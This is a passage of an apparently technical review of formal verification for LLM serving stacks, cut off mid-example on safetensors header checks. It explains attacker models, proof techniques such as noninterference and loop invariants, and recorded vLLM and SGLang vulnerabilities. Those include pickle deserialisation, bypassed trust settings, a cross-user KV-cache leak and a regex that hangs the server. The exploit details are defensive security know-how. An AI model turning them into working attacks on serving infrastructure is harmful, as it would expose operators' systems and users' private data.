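# Formal verification of large language model serving infrastructure

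## How a language model is served, who attacks it, and what a formal proof is

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it must do, for every possible input. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) lists an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a stack of cryptographic protocols among the software that researchers have verified. For large language models, the method applies to the serving stack, which is all the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's reply. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, and answering a request also requires a web server, parsers, a scheduler, programs for the graphics processors (GPUs), an operating system and encryption. This software has the same kinds of bugs as any other, and attackers target it as well as the model.

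"Verification" has two other common uses in AI. Some people mean checking that an output came from a particular model, so that customers can tell whether a provider has swapped in a cheaper one. Others mean proving facts about the neural network as a mathematical function, such as that no slight change to a photograph's pixels will change a classifier's label. Such a proof would not rule out the server leaking every user's prompt, just as verifying the server would not rule out the model giving terrible advice. Titles don't reliably show which meaning is intended. For example, the "verified speculation" in the subtitle of *LLM-42* (2026) is a useful run-time check that involves no theorem about the code. The system generates text by a fast route whose arithmetic can vary, then rechecks the result.

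### The path of a request

When a user types a question into a chat window, the request travels encrypted over HTTPS, and a program at the provider's end has to decrypt it. This is usually a reverse proxy, a web server that receives requests and forwards them to other servers. Providers who want to keep prompts away from their own staff can delay the decryption. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes a design in which the data stays encrypted until it reaches a region of memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine.

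The decrypted request is a short piece of structured text containing the prompt, the name of a model, a limit on the length of the reply and a few settings. A parser turns this text into data structures and passes them to the inference engine, the program that schedules requests and runs the model on GPUs. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces a request through vLLM's code as of August 2025, and the steps below follow that account.

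The server first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. It then attaches an identifier, the arrival time and the user's settings to the request. If several copies of the engine are running, a load balancer picks the least busy one, scoring each as four times its number of waiting requests plus its number of running ones. For example, it would pick an engine with no requests waiting and ten running (score 10) over one with three waiting and two running (score 14). The request then joins the chosen engine's queue.

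The engine works in steps. At each step the scheduler selects some requests, the GPU runs the model on all of them together, and most of them gain one new token. Running requests together is called batching, and the economics of serving depend on it. To produce even one token, the GPU must read the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, and reading them once for fifty requests takes far less time than reading them fifty times. Requests join and leave the batch between steps, so the other requests in a user's batch change constantly.

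The model first processes all the tokens in a request's prompt, a phase called prefill. At every layer, it computes two vectors for each token, a "key" and a "value", which it uses when processing later tokens. These vectors depend only on the token itself and the tokens before it, so they don't change as more tokens are added, and the engine stores them in the KV cache. The model then generates the response one token per pass, a phase called decode. Each pass computes only the newest position and reads the earlier keys and values from the cache. Prefill tends to be limited by the GPU's arithmetic speed, and decode by its memory bandwidth. The engine may split a long prompt into chunks and process them over several steps so that one user's document does not delay other users' requests.

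vLLM divides the KV cache into blocks of 16 tokens by default. A prompt of 17 tokens takes two blocks. The engine keeps a list of free blocks, often hundreds of thousands of them, and a table recording which blocks belong to which request. When memory runs short it can take blocks away from a low-priority request and recompute their contents later.

Many requests begin with the same tokens because an application puts the same instructions in front of every question. Prefix sharing avoids repeating the work by reusing the KV cache from one request for another with the same opening tokens, and the two requests can come from different customers. To find a match, vLLM computes a hash (a short numerical fingerprint) of each full block together with the hash of the block before it, so a match on the fifth block implies, barring collisions, a match on the first four. A "cache salt" mixed into the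 first block restricts reuse to requests that carry the same salt. Blocks stay reusable after the request that created them has finished, until the engine needs the space.

GPU kernels, small programs that run in parallel on a GPU, do the arithmetic. Some multiply matrices, and others compute attention, which lets a token use information from earlier ones. vLLM joins all the requests in a batch into one long sequence, where only array indices separate one customer's text from another's. Position numbers and masks stop each request from attending to the others' tokens.

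Each pass produces logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The sampler uses them to pick a token, either the highest-scoring one or a random one weighted by the scores, and the engine appends it to the reply. This repeats until the model emits an end marker, the reply reaches its length limit, or a stop phrase appears. The engine converts the tokens back into text and frees the blocks, and the web server returns the reply over the encrypted connection, piece by piece if the user asked for streaming. A model too large for one GPU needs worker processes on several GPUs, sometimes on several machines, that pass intermediate results to one another.

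### Five attackers and what they want

Prompts, replies and weights must be decrypted in memory while the model runs because, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, techniques for computing on encrypted values are not yet mature enough for inference at this scale. An attacker may want to steal the weights, which are the most expensive asset in the building, or read other users' data. Others may want to alter the outputs that users receive or cause an outage.

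The weakest attacker is an API client, who can only send requests. In *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assume that this client controls the content, parameters and timing of its requests, when to cancel or disconnect and, where the provider allows it, the choice of adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises the model). The client cannot see the server's private state or choose a victim, but it can still disrupt service for others. In a test on the researchers' own servers, one client repeated a single valid request, never more than one at a time, while eight other clients used the server normally. In 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token. The median wait for those 16 was 18.8 seconds, compared with 12.1 milliseconds beforehand, and the server reported no error.

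A supplier of model files controls the bytes that the server loads at start-up with the operator's permissions. Operators routinely download weights, tokenisers and adapters published by strangers, and some file formats can carry executable code. vLLM's *Security*, the project's guide for operators, describes a similar risk with cache directories. vLLM loads these directories without checking their integrity, and some of the file formats can run arbitrary code, so anyone who can write to the directories may be able to take over the server.

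Another tenant is a customer who shares machinery with the victim. The two may share only a batch of requests, or the tenant may rent a virtual machine on the same physical host and run any code there. In either case, the tenant can attack through shared state, which includes the KV cache, the scheduler and the processor's caches. Zhao and colleagues found a bug in the handling of the KV cache that let one request disturb another. Given a school arithmetic problem whose answer is 87, the model answered 87 when the request ran alone and 63 in all ten trials alongside the attacking request. The attacker could not control what the wrong answer was, and three unrelated attacking prompts produced bit-identical wrong replies. But the replies were fluent and well formatted, so a user who received one would have no reason to doubt it.

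Another attacker has taken over one server process, perhaps through a bug in an image decoder. The attacker can read that process's memory, use its permissions and talk to everything it can talk to, so the damage depends on what the neighbouring processes will accept. In a default vLLM installation, machines that share a model exchange messages unencrypted, and the underlying library accepts connections from anywhere without authorisation. The engine's web server also exposes commands that pause generation or replace the weights, and according to vLLM's documentation, the API key does not protect them. The documentation recommends an isolated network and a strict proxy, which leaves the operator responsible for configuring both correctly.

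The strongest attacker is an operator with access to the host or the hardware, who could be a dishonest employee, the cloud company, or an intruder with an administrator's powers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that this attacker completely controls every machine, the network, and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The attacker can also use physical methods, such as a cold boot attack, which recovers secrets from memory chips after a forced restart. The remaining defences against an operator are in hardware, chiefly processors that encrypt a virtual machine's memory to protect it from the host. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* strongly recommends such protection, where available, for models with dangerous capabilities, whose weights a state might try to steal.

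One attack can move through several of these positions. An API client who finds the right parser bug becomes an attacker inside a process, and from there may gain the operator's powers. A security claim is therefore hard to evaluate if it doesn't specify the attacker, and anyone writing a formal proof has to state the attacker's powers first.

### A proof about a short loop

Verus is a tool that proves properties of programs in the Rust language. One chapter of its tutorial, Verus' *Loops and invariants*, works through a function that adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. In simplified notation it looks like this:

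```
sum_to(n):
    requires   1 + 2 + ... + n  <  2^32
    ensures    result = 1 + 2 + ... + n

    sum = 0
    i = 0
    while i < n:
        invariant   i <= n  and  sum = 1 + 2 + ... + i
        i = i + 1
        sum = sum + i
    return sum
```

The lines marked "requires" and "ensures" are the specification, which states precisely what the program must do. The "requires" line gives the condition the caller must meet, and the "ensures" line gives what the function guarantees in return. The upper limit on n is there because the function keeps its total in 32 bits, which can't hold a number above 4,294,967,295. The largest n whose total fits is 92,681. With 92,682, on a machine whose arithmetic wraps around silently, the function would return 55,607. A programmer who tested it with 10, 100 and 1,000 would not see the error.

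The invariant is a condition that holds when the loop starts and that every iteration preserves. The proof that the function is correct has three parts. First, i and sum both start at 0, and the sum of no numbers is 0, so the invariant holds on entry. Second, if the invariant holds before an iteration, it holds afterward. The body raises i by one and adds the new i to sum, so sum is again 1 + 2 + ... + i. Since i was less than n before the iteration, it is at most n afterward. The addition cannot overflow because the running total never exceeds the final total, which the "requires" line bounds. Third, the loop stops only when i < n is false, which together with i <= n means i = n. Substituting n for i in the invariant gives the "ensures" line.

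That argument covers all 92,682 permitted inputs, including zero, without running the function on any of them. In practice, the verifier Verus checks the argument. It turns each obligation into a logical formula and passes it to Z3, an SMT solver, which is a program that automatically decides many formulas about numbers and data. If the programmer had written i < n as the invariant, Verus would have rejected it, because that condition fails after the last pass. Verus also checks every call to the function from other verified code and reports an error wherever it cannot prove the "requires" line. It then removes the annotations, so the proof adds nothing to the running time.

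An inference engine is also a loop, though a much larger one, and the same style of argument works on it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) built an engine whose central invariant is that every reusable entry in the KV cache equals, bit for bit, the value the engine would get by recomputing that prefix with an empty cache. This holds trivially before any request arrives. They proved that it still holds after the engine admits a request, shares a prefix, evicts a block or writes new values. The same prompt and sampler state therefore give the same output values whatever else the server is doing, a property called determinism. The kind of contamination that turned 87 into 63 would break the invariant.

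A proof is only as good as its specification. For example, Qin and colleagues point out that an engine that returned all zeros to every request would be perfectly deterministic. As proofs become easier to produce, Kleppmann expects the main difficulty to become knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people care about. The properties that matter for a serving stack include noninterference, which means that what one party observes does not depend on another party's secrets, and several more basic ones such as memory safety.

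### Testing, model checking and proof

Engineers use "formal methods" loosely. In *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, Brooker and Desai apply the term to methods ranging from machine-checked theorems to randomised testing, and Amazon's cloud division uses the whole range. For security, it matters a good deal which of these methods someone has used.

Ordinary testing runs a program on inputs a person chose. A fuzzer generates thousands of inputs, mutates them and keeps the ones that trigger new behaviour. Zhao and colleagues built GRIEF, a fuzzer whose inputs are timed sequences of overlapping requests. In eight-hour campaigns on vLLM and SGLang, it helped them find 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the developers have confirmed. The researchers state that a fuzzer cannot prove the absence of bugs, and one of their cases shows why. An SGLang server crashed on a sequence of 53 events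 in which four individually harmless conditions coincided. The fuzzer found that sequence in about two minutes, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

Model checking examines a program's design instead of its code. The engineer describes the system as a set of communicating state machines, in a language such as TLA+ or P, and a tool searches the states that the model can reach for one that violates a stated property. Amazon's engineers did this in P when they changed the S3 storage service so that a reader always sees the latest write, and it exposed several design errors early in development. However, the running code may differ from the model. Model checking could establish that the design of an eviction scheme never frees a block still in use, but a bug in the code could still free one. Since 2023 Amazon has narrowed this gap with a tool that compares logs from real executions with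 what the model permits, though it checks only the executions that happened.

Verus and a similar language, Dafny, prove properties of the program text itself and leave the routine reasoning to an SMT solver. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* describes an authorisation engine that Amazon built in Dafny over four years to behave exactly like its predecessor. The engine handles a billion calls per second. The solver seldom finds a proof by induction unaided, however, and the programmer has to supply hints for harder formulas. The proof may also cover a different program from the one in production. For Cedar, Amazon's language for access policies, engineers proved the security properties of a Dafny implementation and then tested the production version, written in Rust, against it.

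Proof assistants such as Rocq, Lean and Isabelle demand the most work. Someone writes out the argument in steps, using whatever mathematics it needs, and a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* rates these tools the most powerful and trustworthy in the field, but says that even experts find the proofs slow and error-prone to write. Amazon's engineers used the proof assistant HOL Light to prove correct some optimisations of RSA encryption that raised throughput by up to 94 percent on the company's own processors. The proof can come from an untrusted author, including a language model. Kleppmann observes that it does no harm if the model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

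### The trusted computing base

A proof's trusted computing base is everything that has not been proved correct but must be correct for the proof's conclusion to hold in reality. For example, seL4 is a small operating system kernel with a proof in Isabelle that reaches down to its C code. *What the Proofs Assume*, seL4's list of what must still be trusted, includes about 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of boot code, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware itself. On some processor types, the compiler does not have to be trusted, because a separate tool proves that the compiled binary matches the C source. The proof also assumes that no device misbehaves by writing directly to memory, bypassing the processor. GPUs can write directly to memory, so this assumption matters more in a serving stack than in most places where seL4 runs. The confidentiality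 proof covers data stored inside the kernel but not information leaked through timing.

The seL4 developers advise anyone uneasy about the proof to worry about these assumptions and hardly at all about the logic or the proof checker. Verification tools make it dangerously easy to add more assumptions. Verus has an "assume" command that accepts a statement without proof, and a single false assumption is enough to "prove" that 2 + 2 = 5. Any large system also needs a milder kind of assumption, in which the programmer marks a function as external and the tool relies on its stated behaviour without checking its code. Qin and colleagues connect the two halves of Vosti this way. One tool checks the scheduler and the cache, assuming that each GPU kernel treats a request identically in any batch, and a second tool proves that the kernels do. The trusted computing base still includes the translation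 between the two tools, the compiler, the GPU, and an assumption that certain values remain finite, which is not checked at run time.

How much an assumption weakens a proof's protection depends on the attacker. Someone who can only send API requests cannot rewrite the boot code or tamper with a chip, so a proof that assumes both work correctly can still protect against that attacker. seL4's proof assumes untampered hardware, but an operator with physical access can make that assumption false by opening the machine and altering it.

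## Security properties that can be proved, and the recorded flaws each would exclude

A proof about a serving stack needs a narrower claim than "the server is secure", which a proof checker cannot accept or reject. Most of the useful claims are about single runs of the program, and they hold if no run, on any input, does a particular bad thing. Noninterference is harder to prove because it compares two runs, but it is the property that customers who share a server most need.

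### Properties of a single run

Memory safety means, roughly, that a program touches only memory that it has allocated and not yet released, and stays within the bounds of each allocation. *The Meaning of Memory Safety* (Azevedo de Amorim, Hriţcu and Pierce, 2017) defines it more exactly as the property that a program can neither affect nor be affected by memory that it cannot reach. A programmer can then reason about one component without reading the others, even if the others are buggy or malicious. Python checks memory safety at run time, and Rust checks most of it at compile time. C and C++ don't guarantee it, and Python programs often call libraries written in them. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 244 such compiled libraries in vLLM, and Python's checks don't cover the code inside them.

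Functional correctness means that the program computes the right answer, as defined by its specification. Formally, pre(x) ⇒ post(x, P(x)) for every input x, where P(x) is the program's result and "pre" and "post" are the specification's "requires" and "ensures" lines. For a JSON parser, the "ensures" line might state that the parser returns the value the JSON standard assigns to the input bytes, or an error if the standard assigns none. A parser proved correct against that specification could still take an hour or open a network connection while parsing, unless the "ensures" line also rules these out.

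Configuration and authorisation invariants require permission for an action. One example is ran_remote_code(s) ⇒ operator_allowed(s) for every reachable state s, which means that the engine has run Python code supplied with a model only if the operator agreed to it. Another is that no request reaches the model before the server has checked its key. The proof works like the one for the loop invariant, except that it must cover every place in the code that performs the action. If a programmer later adds code that performs the action without the check, the verifier reports an error.

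Progress within a time bound means that every request accepted at time t receives a complete reply or a refusal by time t + B, whatever other clients send. For a language model, B has to grow with the permitted length of the reply. Once B is specified, engineers can detect a violation in a finite log, which they can't do for "every request eventually gets an answer" because the answer might still come later. They can also use ordinary invariants that treat the clock as one more variable. The other properties don't imply this one, since a server that hangs forever leaks nothing and gives no wrong answers.

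A bound on outgoing data limits how many bytes can leave through a connection. In any period of length T, bytes_sent ≤ R × T + b, where R is a rate and b is an allowance for short bursts. The bound protects the model weights after other defences have failed. At 10 gigabytes a day, an intruder would need about 100 days to send out one terabyte. Engineers can prove the bound for a small gateway without proving anything about the engine behind it.

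### Noninterference compares two runs

Shi and colleagues describe the isolation of users' data as a fundamental assumption of model serving that often stays implicit. In 2023 a caching bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles and histories of other people's chats, and OpenAI took the service offline to fix it. Noninterference states the assumption precisely. For a tenant A:

```
for all runs r1 and r2:
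    if    inputs_A(r1)  = inputs_A(r2)
    then  outputs_A(r1) = outputs_A(r2)
```

Prompts from tenants other than A may differ in any way between the two runs. Suppose tenant B's prompt contains a password, and a bug copies part of it into A's reply. Two runs that differ only in the password would then give A different replies, which violates the property. The property also rules out corruption, as in the case Zhao and colleagues describe, where another user's request changed the answer to an arithmetic problem.

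Whoever writes the specification still has to decide what counts as an input and an output. Replies usually involve random choices, so the sampler's random seed has to count as one of A's inputs. A busy server may refuse A's request because B has filled the queue, so the strict property is false for any shared server of finite capacity. A realistic specification therefore compares only the replies that arrive. It must also state whether their arrival time counts as an output, which determines whether the property covers timing side channels. The determinism theorem of Qin and colleagues compares only output values.

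It can be hard to tell from a log whether a property of pairs of runs was violated. *Verifying Relational Properties using Trace Logic* (2019) describes an ordinary property as a set of permitted runs and a relational one as a property of pairs of runs. Properties that relate several runs are called hyperproperties. In an attack by Shi and colleagues, an older flaw in vLLM was used to replace the function that looks up a request's KV cache blocks, so that it always returned the first request's blocks. Alice and Bob then each sent a greeting with their own name, and both received a reply beginning "Hello, Alice!". The error is obvious here, but in most conversations a log of Bob's reply would show nothing wrong, since a name or a fact in it could have come from Bob's prompt or from the model. To be sure, one would need to compare the reply with what Bob would have received in a run that never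 took place, where Alice wrote something else.

Self-composition, a technique from 2004, makes it possible to use a verifier that handles only single runs. The engineer makes a second copy of the program with fresh variable names, runs the two copies one after the other, and asserts that if A's inputs are the same in both, A's outputs are too. The verifier then has to check only single runs of the longer, combined program. *Reductions for Automated Hypersafety Verification* (2019) calls the method complete in theory but impractical. Because the first copy finishes before the second starts, the verifier needs a description of the first result exact enough to compare with the second. For an inference engine, that could mean a formula for everything the neural network computes.

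Product programs avoid this by interleaving the copies. The proof runs a step of one copy, then the matching step of the other, and maintains the invariant that A's values are equal in both. If both copies apply the same function to equal values, the results are equal, so the verifier doesn't have to analyze the function. This greatly reduces the work of verification when the function is a model with a trillion weights.

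The engineer or the tool has to choose which steps to match. *Finding ∀∃ Hyperbugs using Symbolic Execution* (2025) calls this one of the main challenges of the approach, because advancing both copies in lock-step can require intricate invariants. If a serving engine processes A's prompt at step 3 in one run, but a long document from B delays it until step 9 in the other, matching step 3 with step 3 would compare A's arithmetic with someone else's. The proof has to match A's operations by their position in A's text, regardless of when the engine performed them. Qin and colleagues' verifier does something similar inside each GPU kernel, aligning the operations that affect the output values.

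If a program makes arbitrary choices, such as attaching a random identifier to each reply, two runs with the same inputs can give different outputs even though nothing has leaked. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) discusses a weaker property for such programs, called generalised noninterference. For any two runs, there must be a third with A's inputs and outputs from the first and everyone else's secrets from the second. This means that whatever A saw, A could also have seen if the secrets had been different. According to *Prophecy Variables for Hyperproperty Verification* (2022), properties that mix "for all" and "there exists" in this way are much harder to verify than those that use only "for all".

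Generalised noninterference, the weaker property, may also be too weak to be worth proving for language models. A sampler that can in principle pick any token can produce any reply to any prompt. A server that mixed B's prompt into A's context would change which replies were likely, but not which were possible, so it could satisfy the property while leaking heavily. Treating the random seed as an input avoids both problems.

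Another approach is to enforce a stricter rule that can be checked on a single run. In GIFT, Shi and colleagues' system, each byte of private data in GPU memory must have exactly one owner. A monitor launches the GPU kernels for the engine, tracks which user owns each region of memory, and encrypts results with the owner's key before the engine receives them. The engine handles only ciphertext, so even an attacker who controls it cannot read a prompt. GIFT and a version for untrusted hosts reduce throughput by 4 to 10.7 percent. The design does not address side channels, denial of service or wrong results. GIFT is a run-time defence and not a proof, but its monitor is much more realistic to verify than vLLM because it has 5,600 lines of Rust, compared with vLLM's 146,000 lines.

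### A memory error and an address leak

vLLM's developers publish the flaws that people report to them, and many have an identifier, called a CVE number, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Shi and colleagues counted 31 for vLLM and 439 for TensorFlow, an older machine-learning framework. Such counts partly measure how hard people have looked, so they are a poor way to rank projects. The individual records are more useful, because each describes a concrete failure that one can test against the properties above.

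CVE-2026-22778 combines two flaws. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know which address to target. When a client sent vLLM a broken image, the Python imaging library raised an error whose message included the address of an object in memory, and vLLM returned the message to the client. According to NVD, this cut the number of addresses an attacker would have to try from 4 billion to about 8. The attacker could then exploit a separate bug in a JPEG2000 decoder, which wrote past the end of its memory, to run any command on the server. GitLab's advisory *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) adds that only servers running a video model were affected. Requiring an API key on those servers did not prevent the attack, because one route reached the vulnerable code before the server checked the key.

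Memory safety in the decoder would have prevented the takeover but not the address leak. The leak violates noninterference if the specification treats the memory layout as secret, because the same broken image should then produce the same error message wherever the operating system has placed the program's data. The leaking code was ordinary Python, where an object's printed description often includes its address.

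The repair shows why it helps to state the property over all outputs. vLLM's developers wrote a function that strips addresses from error messages and applied it in four places. In June 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-54236* reported that several other paths, including streamed replies and live speech recognition, still sent the raw text. A further advisory in GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes messages that still revealed file paths and a user name after passing through the function. A noninterference proof would have had to cover all of these routes, because the definition applies to everything the client receives.

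### Permissions that the code bypassed

Some models come with their own Python code, and vLLM has a setting, trust_remote_code, that lets an operator refuse to run it. In CVE-2026-27893, two files that implement particular models hard-code this setting to "true" when loading sub-components. According to NVD, a malicious model repository could run code on the server of an operator who had explicitly refused it. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory in an open vulnerability database, notes that the developers had already fixed two earlier bypasses of the setting. Both fixes missed the hard-coded values because they were on different code paths.

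A configuration invariant would have excluded all three bypasses. An engineer could add a "requires" line to the function that loads remote code, stating that the function's argument may be true only if the operator's setting is true. A call with a hard-coded "true" would then fail the build, because the verifier couldn't prove that every operator has opted in.

In CVE-2026-41523, vLLM relied on a check that Python could remove. A model's configuration file can name an activation function, a simple mathematical function applied inside the network, for vLLM to import. vLLM used an "assert" statement to check that the name began with "torch.nn.modules.", the part of the PyTorch library where such functions live, but Python drops assert statements when it runs in optimised mode. Without the check, the file could name other Python objects, and NVD rates the result as arbitrary code execution.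 The record's phrase "any unauthenticated attacker" overstates how easy the flaw was to exploit. According to Corgea's *vLLM*, a reprint of the advisory, the operator had to load the malicious model, use optimised mode, and be serving one particular kind of model.

In Verus, unlike in Python, an "assert" is a claim that the verifier must prove before the program runs. No verifier could prove that an untrusted file contains a safe name, so the programmer would have to write an explicit check that rejects other names, which is also the repair that the advisory suggests. A Python verifier that treated assert as a run-time check might have accepted the original code, but the proof would not have held on any server started in optimised mode. The interpreter's start-up options would therefore be part of the trusted computing base, where they would be easy to overlook. The advisory also notes that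 about 20 places in vLLM call the underlying import function, which does no checking of its own. A "requires" line on that function would impose the same proof obligation on each of them.

vLLM's advisories describe other failures of this type. One let clients use the API without the configured key, because of a flaw in web server software that vLLM relied on. Another concerned operators who had pinned a model to a reviewed version, only for vLLM to load some of its code or weights from an unpinned one. In a third, vLLM dropped the cache salt when a model resumed work after using a tool, so that a tenant could again find out whether someone else had sent a particular prompt.

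### A deserialisation flaw copied between engines

In 2024, Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack received Python objects over unauthenticated network connections and decoded them with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. Pickle can run arbitrary code as it decodes. Lumelsky (2025), in *ShadowMQ*, reports that Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files from one project to another, and SGLang's vulnerable file began "Adapted from vLLM". Meta, NVIDIA and Modular repaired their versions. As of November 2025, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research engine Sarathi-Serve remained vulnerable.

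Lumelsky lists vLLM among the projects that fixed the flaw, because a new engine without it had become the default. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165*, however, the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0. They advised anyone still using it across several machines to put them on a secure network. According to the same record, vLLM's secondary machines connect to a primary one and decode what it sends, so an attacker must first take over the primary machine or redirect its traffic. The flaw is therefore more useful for spreading from one machine to the rest of a cluster than for getting in from outside.

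The repairs enforce different properties. NVIDIA added a keyed checksum, which enforces the authorisation invariant that only messages from holders of a secret key reach the decoder. It would not stop an attacker who had taken over a machine that holds the key. Meta and Modular switched to formats that carry only data. Engineers can then try to prove a stronger property, that the decoder returns a value or an error for every sequence of bytes and has no other effect. This property would exclude the attack whoever sends the bytes. A proof of memory safety would not be enough to exclude it, because pickle runs code by design.

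### Another user's data, and servers that stop

The clearest recorded violation of noninterference is in a GPU kernel. Each token has its own row in an array shared by the batch, and the kernel finds where a row starts by multiplying the row's number by the row length. NVD's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) reports that this multiplication could overflow. For example, if each row holds 32,768 numbers and the index has 32 bits, row 131,072 should start at position 4,294,967,296, but the index wraps around to 0, where the first user's data begins. The last user in the batch could then receive part or all of the first user's result.

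A proof of functional correctness would have excluded this flaw, if the specification required row i of the output to depend only on row i of the input. A bounds check would not have caught it, because position 0 is within the array. Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues' definition of memory safety does not exclude it either, because the kernel needs access to the whole batch and the definition does not cover which customer owns which row.

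GitLab's *CVE-2026-53923* (2026) describes a related flaw that is harder to classify. A GPU kernel that unpacks compressed weights processed too few elements, so the unwritten part of its output still contained whatever had been in that memory before, possibly another user's data. The program accessed only memory it had allocated. This still violates Azevedo de Amorim and colleagues' definition, under which data left over from a released allocation should be unreachable, but a narrower definition that covers only bounds and lifetimes would permit it.

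Progress failures are common in vLLM's advisories, and exploiting them takes little skill. vLLM set no upper limit on how many alternative replies a client could ask for at once, so one request could exhaust the server's memory with millions of copies of itself. A client can also supply a pattern that the reply must match, and the six-character pattern (a+)+b was enough to hang the process that runs the model. The developers added a time limit to two of the components that handle such patterns but missed a third. In another case, 74 extra bytes of settings raised the server's peak memory use from 2,271 to 13,629 mebibytes. A proof of progress would require a limit on every such quantity, including those nobody had thought to attack.

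Only one of the code-execution flaws described here, the image decoder's, was a memory error. The hard-coded setting, the removable assertion and the pickle messages were all logic errors in memory-safe Python. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026) found a similar pattern in 295 GitHub advisories for packages related to language models. The most common categories were code injection (24 advisories), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22), none of which is a memory error. The study found no implementation weakness specific to language models, so the methods that exclude such flaws in other software should work here too.

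In the table, "memory safety" covers all the code involved, including compiled libraries. The table omits a bound on outgoing data because it would not have excluded any of these flaws, though it would limit how much data an attacker could take after exploiting one.

| Flaw | Violated property | Would memory safety alone have sufficed? |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-22778, address in an error message | Noninterference, with the memory layout as the secret | No, but the leak would have been far less useful |
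| CVE-2026-22778, image decoder | Memory safety | Yes |
| CVE-2026-27893, hard-coded trust setting | Configuration invariant | No |
| CVE-2026-41523, check written as an assertion | Authorisation invariant on what a model file may import | No |
| Copied pickle code, including CVE-2025-30165 | Functional correctness of the decoder, with no side effects; authorisation of senders | No |
| CVE-2026-73558, index overflow in a GPU kernel | Noninterference and functional correctness | No |
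| CVE-2026-53923, unwritten GPU memory | Noninterference and functional correctness | Only if the definition covers leftover data |
| Unlimited number of replies per request | Progress within a time bound | No |

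## Parsing requests, media and model files

Parsers are the first code to handle bytes that an attacker has chosen, and they are also the easiest part of the serving stack to verify. Most are small and single-threaded. Each takes a finite input and returns a finite output, so a proof usually has to cover only single runs, not the pairs of runs that noninterference requires. Parsers also usually have a written specification. The JSON and JPEG standards, for example, define which bytes are valid and what they mean, while no standard defines how a scheduler should treat waiting requests.

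### What a serving stack parses

An API client sends an HTTP request containing JSON. Usually at least two programs, the reverse proxy and the web server behind it, parse the HTTP. If they disagree about where a request ends, an attacker can hide a second request inside the first and get it past the proxy's rules. A proof that both parsers implement the same format specification would rule out this attack, which memory safety alone would not prevent.

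Clients of some models also send images and video. The decoders for these are the largest parsers in the stack because they decompress the data as well as read its structure, and many are old C or C++ code written for speed. Even a correct decoder needs a size limit, because a PNG file of roughly 10 megabytes can hold a blank image of 60,000 by 60,000 pixels that decompresses to 10.8 gigabytes. vLLM has such limits, but *Issues found*, a list of flaws in open-source projects from the security firm Trail of Bits, includes two ways around them that a memory-safe decoder would not have prevented. In one, settings in the request enlarge a tiny image before the server checks the length of the prompt. In the other, a negative number of frames disables the cap on video frames.

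A chat template turns the messages of a conversation into one string, with markers that show who wrote what. Model publishers write templates in Jinja, a small language with loops and conditions, and usually ship them with the model, so a server that renders a template runs a third party's program. A proof about the template parser would show only that the server reads this program correctly. A more useful proof would cover the interpreter and show that no template can access anything except the conversation or run for longer than a set limit.

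Model weights come in several formats. A safetensors file is a short JSON header followed by raw numbers. GGUF, the format of the llama.cpp engine, has a binary header that often includes the chat template. Many older PyTorch models use pickle, the Python format behind the flaw that developers copied from engine to engine.

### Why no proof can make pickle safe

A pickle file is a program for a simple machine that works on a stack of values. One instruction fetches a Python function by name, and another calls it with arguments stored in the file. Python uses these instructions to rebuild objects of any type, but a malicious file can use the same instructions to run a shell command.

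The pickle format requires the parser to make the function calls specified in the file, so a functionally correct parser has to run an attacker's command if the file contains one. Verifying the parser's functional correctness would therefore mean proving that it always runs such commands.

The remedy is to accept a smaller language. PyTorch has a restricted loading mode that permits only a fixed list of functions needed to rebuild weights. Engineers could prove that such a loader never calls anything outside the list. However, the listed functions have bugs of their own and would join the trusted computing base unless someone verified them too. The Safetensors format contains no instructions, which makes it a much better target for a proof.

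### A worked example: the safetensors header

A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that hold a number, N. The next N bytes are the JSON header, and the rest of the file is data. The header has an entry for each tensor, which is an array of numbers such as one layer's weight matrix. The entry gives the type of the elements, the array's shape, and the positions in the data where the tensor begins and ends. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 two-byte numbers, it might look like this:

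```
"layer0.weight": { "dtype": "F16",
                   "shape": [4096, 4096],
                   "data_offsets": [0, 33554432] }
```

The engine later uses the shape to find individual numbers in the data, so the loader has to check that the shape and the positions agree. Suppose the data is L bytes long, each element takes s bytes, and the tensor's dimensions are d1 to dk. The loader should accept the entry only if

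```
0 <= begin <= end <= L    and    end - begin = s × d1 × ... × dk
```

The multiplication here is the ordinary kind, on whole numbers of any size. A processor's 64-bit multiplication is different, because it keeps only the remainder after division by 2^64. A natural way to write the check overlooks this:

```
check(shape, s, begin, end, L):
    ensures   if the result is true, the property above holds

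    n = s
    for d in shape:
        invariant   n = s × (product of the dimensions read so far)
        n = n * d
    return begin <= end and end <= L and end - begin == n
```

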